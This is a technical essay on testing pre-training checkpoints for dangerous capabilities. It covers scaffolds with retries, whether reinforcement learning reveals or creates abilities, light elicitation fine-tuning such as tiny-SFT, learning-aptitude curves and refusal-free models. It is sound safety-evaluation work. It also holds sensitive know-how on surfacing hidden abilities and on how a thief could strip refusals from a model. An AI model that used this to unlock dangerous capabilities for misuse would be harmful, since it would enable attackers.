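A scaffold can raise a score without changing the weights. With one retry per step, a model that produces valid actions 70% of the time would complete 6% of the 30-step tasks instead of 0.002%, and with two retries it would complete 44%. These figures assume that retries are independent, which may be too optimistic for a checkpoint that repeats the same faulty command, as one from K2-Horizon did. A scaffold can also shorten the log by replacing old steps with a summary, which helps a model that hasn't yet trained on long texts.

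A base checkpoint may be unable to use a scaffold designed for finished models. Yu and colleagues note that scores from tests that use a scaffold reflect both the model and the scaffold, and aren't comparable across agent formats. Using one standard scaffold for every checkpoint makes the scores easy to compare, but the early ones are too low. Adapting the scaffold to each checkpoint gives fairer estimates but makes the scores less comparable.

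### Hidden or not there yet

The causes call for different remedies because some hide latent capability and others mean that the capability is still missing.

| Cause | What a low score may mean | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | The ability is there but hidden | Score the answer text, start from a partly completed session, or teach the format with a short fine-tuning run |
| Unsettled weights | Mostly hidden | Average recent checkpoints, or run a decay on a copy |
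| Missing late data | Not there yet | Train further and test again; until then, leave a safety buffer |
| Rare success | Hidden, if the success rate is above zero | Make many attempts and check each one; for long tasks, test single steps |
| No extended reasoning | Could be either | Fine-tune briefly on long worked solutions, then allow many tokens |
| No scaffold | Hidden, if the model can use one | Build a scaffold that suits the checkpoint and allows retries |

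Averaging checkpoints gives the clearest evidence that unsettled weights hide ability, because it involves no training and any ability it brings out was already in the checkpoints. A decay run is weaker evidence because the model also trains on more text. If the developer also changes the data, as NVIDIA did, the result mixes hidden ability with new learning.

Whether an ability counts as hidden or missing also depends on how much further training is allowed. In 2023, Anthropic set the limit at 1% of the total training cost. The long-document phase of Nemotron 3 Super used about 0.2% of its training tokens, although very long sequences take more compute per token. Someone who stole a model and had the right data might be able to afford a similar phase. The last 5 trillion tokens, which came with better data and a falling learning rate, made up 20% of the training, far above such a limit.

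A tester can first try easy fixes, such as changing the answer format, averaging recent checkpoints, allowing more attempts, or adding a scaffold with retries. If the score rises, the original result was too low. If it stays at zero, the tester still can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the fixes were inadequate. Even a model that lacks the ability may gain it from the data planned for the rest of the training run.

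## Does post-training reveal abilities or create them?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model something new because it supplies worked solutions. Whether reinforcement learning (RL) can do the same is disputed, because it usually only scores the model's own attempts. If RL just makes rare successes common, sampling a checkpoint enough times will show nearly everything RL could bring out, which sets an upper limit on what that stage can produce. But if RL creates abilities, no test of the checkpoint can set such a limit.

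In a strict sense, RL never creates an ability, because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so any checkpoint could in principle produce any answer. But that probability can be too small to matter in practice. If a correct solution is 100 tokens long and the checkpoint gives each token a probability of one half, the chance of producing that text is about 1 in 10³⁰. Researchers therefore ask whether the trained model solves problems that the original model fails to solve in k attempts, and the answer depends heavily on k.

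### Base models that catch up

The debate largely goes back to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* whether RL-trained models solve more problems or the same ones more often. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to versions trained with RL on mathematics, without SFT first. Each model got up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

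The RL versions solved clearly more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version with 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

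Yue and colleagues also ran RL on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves and tested it during training. The figures are percentages of competition-level problems solved.

| Measure | Base model | 150 steps of RL | 300 steps | 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, training problems | 9.9 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 42.5 |
| pass@256, training problems | 67.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| pass@1, new problems | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
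| pass@256, new problems | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

Their explanation is that RL can only reinforce outputs the model already produces. Outputs very different from its usual ones are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training makes solutions that were already fairly likely more likely, and rarer ones less likely.

The loss of coverage is not uniform. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark, pass@256 rose slightly under all six, from 96.2% to between 96.4% and 97.4%. Their results fit the milder claim that RL leaves the set of solvable problems roughly unchanged at first and narrows it if training continues.

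In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) looked at which problems a model gains or loses the ability to solve, since an average can hide both changes. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. The table counts the problems that each model solved at least once.

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after RL | Only after | Only before | Neither |
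|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

For every model, the questions it could no longer solve after RL outnumbered those it could newly solve, although RL made the models far more reliable on some of the questions they could solve both before and after. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its predecessor in 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every instance. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its predecessor 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and its predecessor 40%.

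### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give the idea of a hidden ability a precise form. Take a source of good answers, such as an expert, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the source gives answer y to question x. Let π̂(y|x) be the model's probability for the same answer. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ],

where the answers y come from the source. It is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than the source does, so lower is better. If an expert writes a certain solution half the time and a checkpoint writes it once in a thousand attempts, the ratio is 500. The checkpoint covers that solution at N = 1,000 but not at N = 100.

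Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one that scores best on a check. With about N samples, the model falls short of the source by an amount roughly proportional to Cov_N. When the check is perfect, the success rate of Best-of-N is pass@N.

The proof doesn't establish that a checkpoint's coverage limits what RL can achieve, which would follow if RL could do no more than Best-of-N. Chen and colleagues note that RL often fails where coverage is poor, but say the minimal conditions for it to work are unknown. Their theory mostly concerns pre-training and explains why predicting the next token tends to produce models with good coverage.

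A falling loss is a poor guide to what post-training will reveal, because loss is an average, while coverage depends on the good answers that the model rates as very unlikely. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to find paths through two kinds of graph that it couldn't tell apart, one of which made up 90% of the examples. The model's predictions kept improving on average during training, but coverage improved and then got worse, because the model fitted the common kind at the expense of the rare one. The best checkpoint for later training came from the middle of the run.

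### RL during pre-training

The most direct evidence for the other side comes from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a Harvard paper by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026). They trained a model with a billion weights from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. To copies of each of several checkpoints from that training, they applied RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL, and they tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The checkpoints without RL or SFT were given eight solved examples first, so an unfamiliar format explains less of their low scores than it might have without the examples.

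After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, direct RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. It also raised pass@32, which should change little if RL only makes existing successes more frequent. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions.

When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 considerably. RL then followed the familiar pattern, raising pass@1 further but slightly lowering pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on solutions to the same problems has little left to discover, so RL only refines what SFT taught. The order matters less to a tester with a base checkpoint, because both routes ended with a higher pass@32 than the checkpoint's. With SFT first, SFT added more to pass@32 than RL later removed.

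Some RL runs from the earliest checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, failed depending on the random seed, and the headline figures come from runs that worked. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but pass@1 on GSM8K barely changed and pass@32 fell. The model's reward on held-out problems stayed at 10%, the amount given for correct formatting without a correct answer. A tester who tries RL once on an early checkpoint and sees no gain may have had an unlucky seed.

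RL also helped less on harder problems. On MATH, direct RL stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pre-training. Adding ten billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pre-training narrowed the gap, while a model four times as large, trained on the original text, gained no more from RL than the small one. This fits fairly well with the view that post-training reveals abilities, since the gains from RL depended on what the model had learned in pre-training.

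### Longer runs, new combinations and tools

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their RL runs were too short. ProRL trained a model for much longer and argued that RL can expand a model's abilities, especially where the base model is weak. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. On three kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts they show. But it also failed 175 questions that the base model could solve, and solved only 48 that the base model couldn't. In a separate 300-step run, pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, and early gains on two harder benchmarks disappeared by the end.

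RL might also create an ability by combining skills that a model already has, but the evidence conflicts. *OMEGA (2025)* reports that models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills became good at each one, often with success rates above 69%, but usually still failed problems that needed two of them together. In most settings, their success rates stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of strategy.

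*Select and Improve (2026)* describes a cleaner test using chains of small calculations, where each result feeds into the next. When SFT included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. RL did not help with chains if SFT had covered only single calculations, even though the model could do each calculation. Another group had earlier found that RL could teach models to combine skills they already had, and nobody has fully explained why the results differ.

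*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents? (2026)* reports the most worrying result for dangerous-capability tests. It varies the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which an agent can act and see what happens. On tool-use tasks that required combining several steps, the RL-trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics.

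Compounding errors could explain this even if RL only makes the agent more reliable at each step. Raising per-step reliability from 70% to 97% raises the success rate on a 30-step task from almost zero to 40%. A tester who only checked whether the base model completed the whole task would have almost no warning of that improvement.

### How far the evidence reaches

A model that solves a problem only after thousands of attempts may have guessed the answer. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and 8,192 would almost always include it. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, ProRL's predecessor solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL solved 83.3%. Wu and colleagues also found that RL makes a model's final answers less varied. Some of the apparent loss of ability on this benchmark could therefore come from fewer lucky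 guesses.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it had one for 5 of the 6 hardest problems they could judge. The samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Luck probably explains part of the result on AIME and little of the result on code.

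The evidence that post-training creates abilities has the opposite weakness, because it comes from too few attempts per problem. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%. Its pass@32 would rise from 3% to 81%, which looks like a new ability, but the original model would have a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once in 4,096 attempts. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs (2025)* has the same limitation, since it goes only up to 16 attempts. Within that range, it reports that RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights kept a wide lead over their base versions on science questions, but that the lead shrank for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

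The Harvard explanation, that SFT turns expansion into sharpening, doesn't cover all the cases either. It fits ProRL, whose starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, but not the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues, which showed sharpening without an SFT stage. The pre-training data for their base models may have included similar solutions, or the Harvard model might also have shown sharpening with a few hundred more attempts.

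All of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and most of it is from mathematics. The RL runs were also modest. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, while the resumed Olmo 3 run went to 2,300 and its scores were still rising. Frontier developers presumably do far more RL. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more RL would overtake its base model, and they named training with tools over many turns as a promising way to achieve this.

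### What a tester can conclude

Both sides agree that SFT can add abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same problems, once by SFT and once by RL. With 256 attempts, SFT kept or increased the number of solved problems on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. If a developer plans to train on solutions from a stronger model, sampling the base checkpoint can't establish an upper limit on what the finished model will be able to do, even if RL creates no new abilities.

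A checkpoint taken after SFT gives a better basis for such a limit, because in the experiments on both sides, RL after SFT mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The tester would have to use short tasks that can be checked automatically, allow hundreds or thousands of attempts, and compare that result, instead of pass@1, with the capability threshold. In 2023, Anthropic set one of its thresholds at a 50% success rate. On the graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's predecessor would have scored far below such a threshold with one attempt and ProRL far above it, although 2,048 attempts with the predecessor would already have shown the ability that RL revealed.

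If RL does create abilities, testing even the checkpoint after SFT gives only a lower limit on what the finished model can do, so the developer has to test again as RL proceeds. A trial RL run on a copy would reveal more, but Bansal and colleagues needed several days for theirs, on a very small model, and a trial from an early checkpoint may have to be repeated with several random seeds. For long tasks with tools, a cautious tester should assume that RL creates abilities, whichever side is right, because sampling whole attempts can't rule it out. Testing single steps can at least show how close the checkpoint is to the reliability the whole task requires.

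## How does light fine-tuning bring out what a checkpoint can do?

Light elicitation fine-tuning briefly trains a copy of a checkpoint on the kind of task in the test, solely to make the test fairer. If the copy still scores low, the tester can be more confident that the checkpoint lacks the ability, because an unfamiliar format is a less likely explanation. But fine-tuning can also teach new abilities, so the tester has to keep the run small and choose its data carefully.

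### The procedure

1. Copy the checkpoint. The main run continues from the original weights, so the test can't affect the product.
2. Choose training data that teach the format and method of the test but not its answers. The examples can show how to answer with a letter, call a tool or reason at length. Before a hacking test, for instance, the copy could practise on ordinary programming sessions in the same kind of terminal. Any example that overlaps with a test question has to go.
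3. Train briefly, with the same data and the same number of steps for every checkpoint in the comparison.
4. Test the copy in the format it has just practised.
5. Record the score and delete the copy. A copy that follows instructions and has had no safety training is more useful to a thief than the checkpoint it came from.

Light fine-tuning can use anything from tens of thousands of multiple-choice questions to more than 16 billion tokens of training text. Even the larger runs are tiny compared with pre-training. One used 6.33 billion tokens on a model pre-trained on 11.8 trillion, adding about 0.05%, far below Anthropic's 2023 limit of 1%.

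The second step is the hardest because method and ability overlap. A worked solution to a mathematics problem shows a model how to lay out an answer but also teaches it some mathematics. A tester can check for this by training a weaker model on the same data. If both models end up with similar scores, the data probably taught the skill. If the scores stay far apart, most of the difference was already in the models.

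### Where the idea came from

In 2024, two groups fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints for different reasons. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) wanted to forecast emergence, the point at which models that had done no better than chance on a task begin to succeed, using only models from before that point. On the GSM8K word problems, they found that fine-tuned models began to succeed at a lower level of general capability than models that were only given examples in a prompt. More fine-tuning data lowered that level further.

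Models fine-tuned on more data start to beat chance with less pre-training compute, and the regularity of this pattern makes a forecast possible. To illustrate with invented numbers, models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples might start to beat chance at 1 unit of compute, those fine-tuned on 1,000 at 2 units, and those fine-tuned on 100 at 4 units. Each tenfold cut in data doubles the compute needed, so a model that sees only ten examples, all in its prompt, should start to succeed at about 8 units, although nobody has yet trained one that large. Snell and colleagues fit a curve, which they call an emergence law, to real results of this kind.

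Safety testers could use such a forecast to anticipate an ability before ordinary tests show any sign of it. But the forecast covers what larger models will do with a few examples in the prompt, and doesn't predict what a long RL run will add.

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) studied what pre-training contributes to a fine-tuned model. They took checkpoints from throughout OLMo-1B's pre-training and trained copies of each on 6,000 examples of a single task. In one of these tasks, MNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With four solved examples in the prompt, the untuned checkpoints scored at the same low level throughout pre-training. The tuned copies did much better at every point, and copies of later checkpoints did better than copies of earlier ones. Pre-training had been improving the model at this task all along, but the prompted test couldn't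 detect it.

Fine-tuning helped where something had kept a checkpoint from showing an ability, but much less where the score already reflected that ability. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, which OLMo-1B learned to do during pre-training. Tuned copies did no better on it than the checkpoints they came from, even early in the run when scores were still poor. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these copies had trained on general instructions instead of on HellaSwag itself. But the same general training did improve scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that the untuned model had never learned to answer.

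Sun and Dredze also found that a fine-tuned copy of an early checkpoint did well only if the test used the same prompt format as the fine-tuning examples, while copies of later checkpoints also worked with a differently worded instruction. A tester who fine-tunes on one format and tests on another will therefore understate the ability of early checkpoints the most, which will make progress during the run look faster than it was.

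### Teaching the letters

Bunn and colleagues developed a method that uses light fine-tuning to test checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned copies of ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of OLMo-1B's pre-training. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps on 32 questions at a time, half from SciQ, a science test, and half from SWAG, a test of everyday common sense. It had to produce only the letter of the right option. That letter varied between questions, so always favouring A did not help.

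The untuned model had learned many answers but could not give their letters. The table shows, in percentages, how much of this knowledge the last checkpoint recovered.

| Test | Untuned, by letter | Untuned, by text | Tuned on both sets | Tuned on SciQ only | Tuned on SWAG only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 35.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 27.5 | 22.5 | 37.6 | 40.7 | 29.6 |
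| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 45.6 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 24.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 | 33.5 | 52.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| CopyColors, four options | 31.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.0 |
| CopyColors, ten options | 9.0 | 97.0 | 85.0 | 99.0 | 15.0 |

On ARC-Easy, tuning on both sets raised the model's score from chance to 57.9%, about 12 points above the result from scoring by the text of the answer. On ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, only the tuned scores rose steadily from the first checkpoint to the tenth, while the untuned scores stayed flat or jumped around. Without the fine-tuned copies, a tester could have concluded that the model had learned no science from nearly a trillion tokens of training.

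On PIQA, by contrast, the tuned model scored 62.4%, while the untuned model reached 73.4% when scored by text. Bunn and colleagues offer no explanation. PIQA questions have two options and the training questions had four, but that difference does not seem to explain the lower score, because the tuned model got every two-option CopyColors question right. A tester should therefore run both versions and keep the higher score.

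In the last two columns, two runs of the same length on the same checkpoint produced ARC-Easy scores 23 points apart because they used different data. After 32,000 practice questions from SWAG alone, the model still got a third of the four-option colour questions wrong, so it hadn't fully learned to match options to letters. A trivial test like CopyColors is a useful check on the fine-tuning, because if the fine-tuned copy fails it, a low score on the real test can't be trusted.

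The training may have taught more than the format. When Bunn and colleagues varied the number of SWAG examples from 10 to 50,000 with the number of steps fixed, scores kept rising up to the largest set. Learning to answer with a letter should presumably take far fewer examples. Either SWAG is a poor way to teach the format, or the extra examples also improved the model's common sense. The HellaSwag result raises a similar doubt, because that test closely resembles SWAG in format and reasoning.

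### Progress that base scores miss

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, applied the same idea to a model much larger than OLMo-1B. Their model, 801-30B-A3B, has 30 billion weights, and a team at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI trained it from scratch in three months. Their version of the fine-tuning, tiny-SFT, uses 6.33 billion tokens split almost equally between mathematics, science and code, with about 5% of examples in following instructions. The team fine-tuned 23 checkpoints separately and tested each on 13 benchmarks meant for finished models. They tested the untuned checkpoints on a different set of 22 benchmarks, so only the trends are comparable.

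Over two long stretches of training, the base scores suggested that the model had stopped improving.

| Stretch of pre-training | Base average, start to end | Tuned average, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens | 60.96 to 60.76 | 65.34 to 66.83 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion tokens | 64.59 to 65.21 | 70.54 to 72.93 |

The tuned scores in the two rows aren't comparable because the team trained copies of early checkpoints on the data twice and copies of later checkpoints only once. Early checkpoints got the second pass because they follow instructions less well.

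Tuning also changed which checkpoint scored best. The rank correlation between base and tuned scores was 0.796 among the 13 checkpoints with two passes, but only 0.438 among the 10 with one pass. In the early group, the checkpoint at step 210,000 rose from sixth by base score to first after tuning. In the late group, the checkpoint with the best base score fell to sixth.

Cai and colleagues ran each fine-tuning only once, so some of these differences could be luck, and they warn against reading much into small gaps between neighbouring checkpoints. But their scores suggest that the luck was limited. The rank correlation between tuned score and number of training steps works out at about 0.96 in both groups, compared with about 0.84 for the base scores in the early group and 0.42 in the late one. More training doesn't guarantee more ability, but if the tuned scores were mostly noise, they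 would be unlikely to rise so steadily with training.

It is less clear why the base scores stalled. The formats may have been unfamiliar, or the weights may not have settled because the team held the learning rate constant throughout the run that produced these checkpoints. Fine-tuning usually ends with a low learning rate, which would also settle the weights. Comparing tiny-SFT with averaging the same checkpoints would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

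To check that tiny-SFT resembles real post-training, the team applied it to the base model of Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared the result with Qwen's own finished version. The tiny-SFT version scored higher on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, so a short run can stand in for a long one on such tests. But a method that only revealed latent capability would rarely beat the finished model, so the data must also have taught the model something. This could make the estimate somewhat high, but for a safety test that is less dangerous than an estimate that is too low.

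### How fast a checkpoint learns

A single score after fine-tuning depends on where the tester stops. Cai and colleagues therefore also measure what they call learning aptitude. They fine-tune a model on data for one kind of task, test it several times along the way, and fit a line to the scores:

s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N/N₀).

N is the amount of fine-tuning data so far, and N₀ is the amount at the first test. The starting score is b, and k is the number of points that the model gains each time the data increase tenfold. Solving for N gives the amount of data needed to reach a target score s*:

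N* = N₀ · 10^((s* − b)/k).

Suppose the target score is 60. A model with b = 50 and k = 5 needs two tenfold increases in fine-tuning data, to 100 N₀. A model with b = 45 and k = 15 needs only one, to 10 N₀. If N₀ is 100 million tokens, the first model needs 10 billion tokens and the second needs 1 billion. Someone who stole both models and could fine-tune each on 5 billion tokens would get only the second to the target. A tester who stopped at N₀ would have judged the second model safer, because it scored 5 points lower there.

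Something similar happened on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. After 55 steps of fine-tuning, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. But 801-30B-A3B gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in steps, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. From step 697 on, 801-30B-A3B was ahead, and after 3,485 steps it led by 48.7 to 46.3. The formula is only a rough guide to when one model overtakes the other. Lines with those slopes drawn through the scores at step 55 would cross near step 2,400, more than three times too late.

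On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero in the first three tests, up to step 120, and then rose to 8.8% by step 1,922. A straight line doesn't fit scores that stay at zero and then climb. A tester who had stopped at step 120 would have found no ability. After the same training, 801-30B-A3B went from 27.0% to 43.4%.

So far, Cai and colleagues have used learning aptitude only to compare different models. They suggest also measuring it at checkpoints of a single run, where a rising slope could be an early sign that later fine-tuning will achieve more. The line can't keep rising forever, since no score exceeds 100%, and predictions far beyond the tested amounts of data are not very reliable.

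### The same practice for everyone

Raw scores also mislead when a tester compares different models. One developer may have mixed thousands of exam questions into pre-training and another almost none, which gives the first model an advantage on exams even if it has learned no more about the subjects. Giving every model the same task training just before the test removes much of that advantage. The same applies to two checkpoints from one run if the developer added instruction data between them.

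Cai and colleagues trained six base models on the same 6.33 billion tokens. The table shows average scores before and after, and the scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The two averages cover different sets of 13 benchmarks.

| Base model | Average before | Average after | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.7 | 83.8 | 67.0 | 82.1 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 80.0 |
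| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 73.1 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 79.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.5 | 78.8 | 59.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.2 | 78.3 | 45.2 | 77.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.7 | 63.5 | 43.6 | 72.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, the best and worst base models were nearly 26 points apart before tuning and fewer than 10 points apart afterwards. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 32 points and overtook Nemotron-3-Nano, which had been 14 points ahead. Brief fine-tuning on mathematics, science and code is unlikely to have added that much knowledge of the exam's many subjects, so most of the original gap probably came from differences in practice rather than knowledge.

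The six models' average scores, however, put them in the same order before and after fine-tuning. When models differ a lot and the tester averages over many tests, base scores may rank them well enough. The disagreements in the 801-30B-A3B run arose between checkpoints whose base averages were often less than a point apart. A developer comparing neighbouring checkpoints therefore has more to gain from equal training than one choosing between unrelated models.

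Models with similar scores before fine-tuning can also score very differently after the same fine-tuning. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 801-30B-A3B were almost level on the base benchmarks. After tuning, 801-30B-A3B averaged 28.7% on five tests of factual knowledge, long documents and learning from context, while Nemotron-3.5-Lightning averaged 10.5%, the lowest of the six models.

### How much of the finished score a short run recovers

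A developer needs to know how close a lightly tuned copy comes to the finished model. In the clearest comparison, Yu and colleagues trained three base models on the same internal data for 1,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens, and tested them on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold and settings. The last column divides each model's score after this short run by the finished model's published score.

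| Base model | Untuned | After the short run | Finished model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.0% | 28.5% | 38.8% | 73% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.0% | 53.1% | 60.5% | 88% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 61.2% | 69.2% | 88% |

After light fine-tuning, two models that had solved nothing reached roughly three-quarters or more of their finished scores. This is by far the strongest evidence for the method, because untuned checkpoints are most misleading on long agentic tasks. The results also pass the check for whether the training data simply taught the skill. The same training left the weakest and strongest models 33 points apart, so much of what it brought out depended on the base model.

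The shares are approximate because the finished models differ in post-training and scaffold. The training data are internal, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resembled the test. All three models had completed pre-training, and nobody has published the same comparison for checkpoints from the middle of a run.

Even taken at face value, the results leave a gap of 7 to 10 points between the tuned checkpoints and the finished models. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 60%, the tuned Nemotron-Super would have scored well below it, at 53.1%, and the finished model just above it, at 60.5%. Light fine-tuning therefore reduces the need for a safety buffer but doesn't remove it.

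With the right pre-training, a checkpoint can rival finished models after a short fine-tuning run. 801-30B-A3B fixed 69.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified after what Cai and colleagues describe as the same light fine-tuning, with no RL. The finished Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 69.1% in their tests. The CyberGym result matters more for safety because that benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. 801-30B-A3B scored 38.9%, second among eight models and within half a point of the best. The other seven had all been through their developers' own post-training.

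The fine-tuning data covered mathematics, science, code and instructions, with no category for agent sessions. The team had produced more than 100 billion tokens of agent sessions, but it mixed agent data into pre-training only in the last stage, after the last of the 23 checkpoints in the tiny-SFT experiment. Light fine-tuning of any of those checkpoints would probably have shown much less skill at agent tasks, and given little sign of what the last 200 billion tokens would add.

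### Prompts, tuned copies and models without refusals

A tester who doesn't want to train the model can put solved examples in the prompt instead, which researchers call few-shot prompting. This is quick and doesn't change the weights, so it can't accidentally teach the model a lasting ability. But early checkpoints may not be able to learn from a prompt yet. Three solved examples didn't improve OLMo-1B's score on ARC-Easy, while training on 32,000 questions more than doubled it.

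Length also makes agentic tests harder. The agent sessions in the 801-30B-A3B data averaged about 91,000 tokens, while the 23 checkpoints had trained on sequences of 4,096. Not even one complete example would have fit, so a tester would have to shorten the examples or start the model partway through a session.

Another candidate is a refusal-free model, often called "helpful-only". It gets full post-training to follow instructions and perform as well as possible, except for the part that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. This is useful because safety training can hide an ability without removing it. For example, a biology test can't measure what a finished model knows about pathogens if the model refuses to discuss them.

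The refusal-free version is a better test subject than the base model, both for exams and for programming and autonomous work. Some people conclude that developers should test the base model because it has never learned to refuse. That may work reasonably well for exams, but it works poorly for programming and autonomous work, because customers pay for those abilities and post-training develops them instead of suppressing them. If a base model fixes no bugs in an ordinary scaffold, testing it can't show what safety training might be hiding in a finished model that fixes 80%. The refusal-free version is also much closer to what a thief could produce by fine-tuning the refusals away.

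| Test subject | What the tester adds | When it is available | What a low score can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with few-shot prompts | A few solved examples | At any time | Very little on long tasks |
| Lightly tuned copy | Thousands of examples, up to billions of tokens | At any time, after a short training run | Some latent capability, if the data suited the test |
| Refusal-free model | Full post-training without refusals | Near the end of development | Most finished capability, apart from better scaffolds and later training |

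Some researchers are uneasy about creating refusal-free models, since a capable model that will help with anything is dangerous to have on a server. These models are also available too late to give an early warning.

A lightly tuned copy of a checkpoint can follow instructions long before the finished model is ready, and it is unlikely to refuse requests if the tester keeps refusals out of the training examples. A developer that has released models before can also reuse some of the post-training data from its last refusal-free model. This brings the checkpoint's training closer to what it will eventually receive, though the older data won't include any improvements the developer has made since.

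## When does light fine-tuning give the wrong answer?

A lightly tuned checkpoint scores too low if an ability depends on training it hasn't had yet, and too high if the fine-tuning examples teach the skill the test is meant to measure. Scores after fine-tuning can also rank two checkpoints in the wrong order.

### Training that a short run can't replace

Light fine-tuning leaves out RL and any mid-training data that the checkpoint hasn't seen. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing data matters for programming agents. They trained copies of two NVIDIA base models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion weights) and Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion), on up to 500 billion more tokens. About two-thirds of this text was ordinary software-engineering material, such as whole code repositories and proposed changes with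 their discussions. A tenth was records of agent sessions.

The original models and the mid-trained copies then got the same SFT, either a short run of 33 billion tokens or a full run of 100 billion. Even the short run was about twice as long as Yu and colleagues' run. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Lightning solved after the full run.

| Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
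|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 300 billion | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

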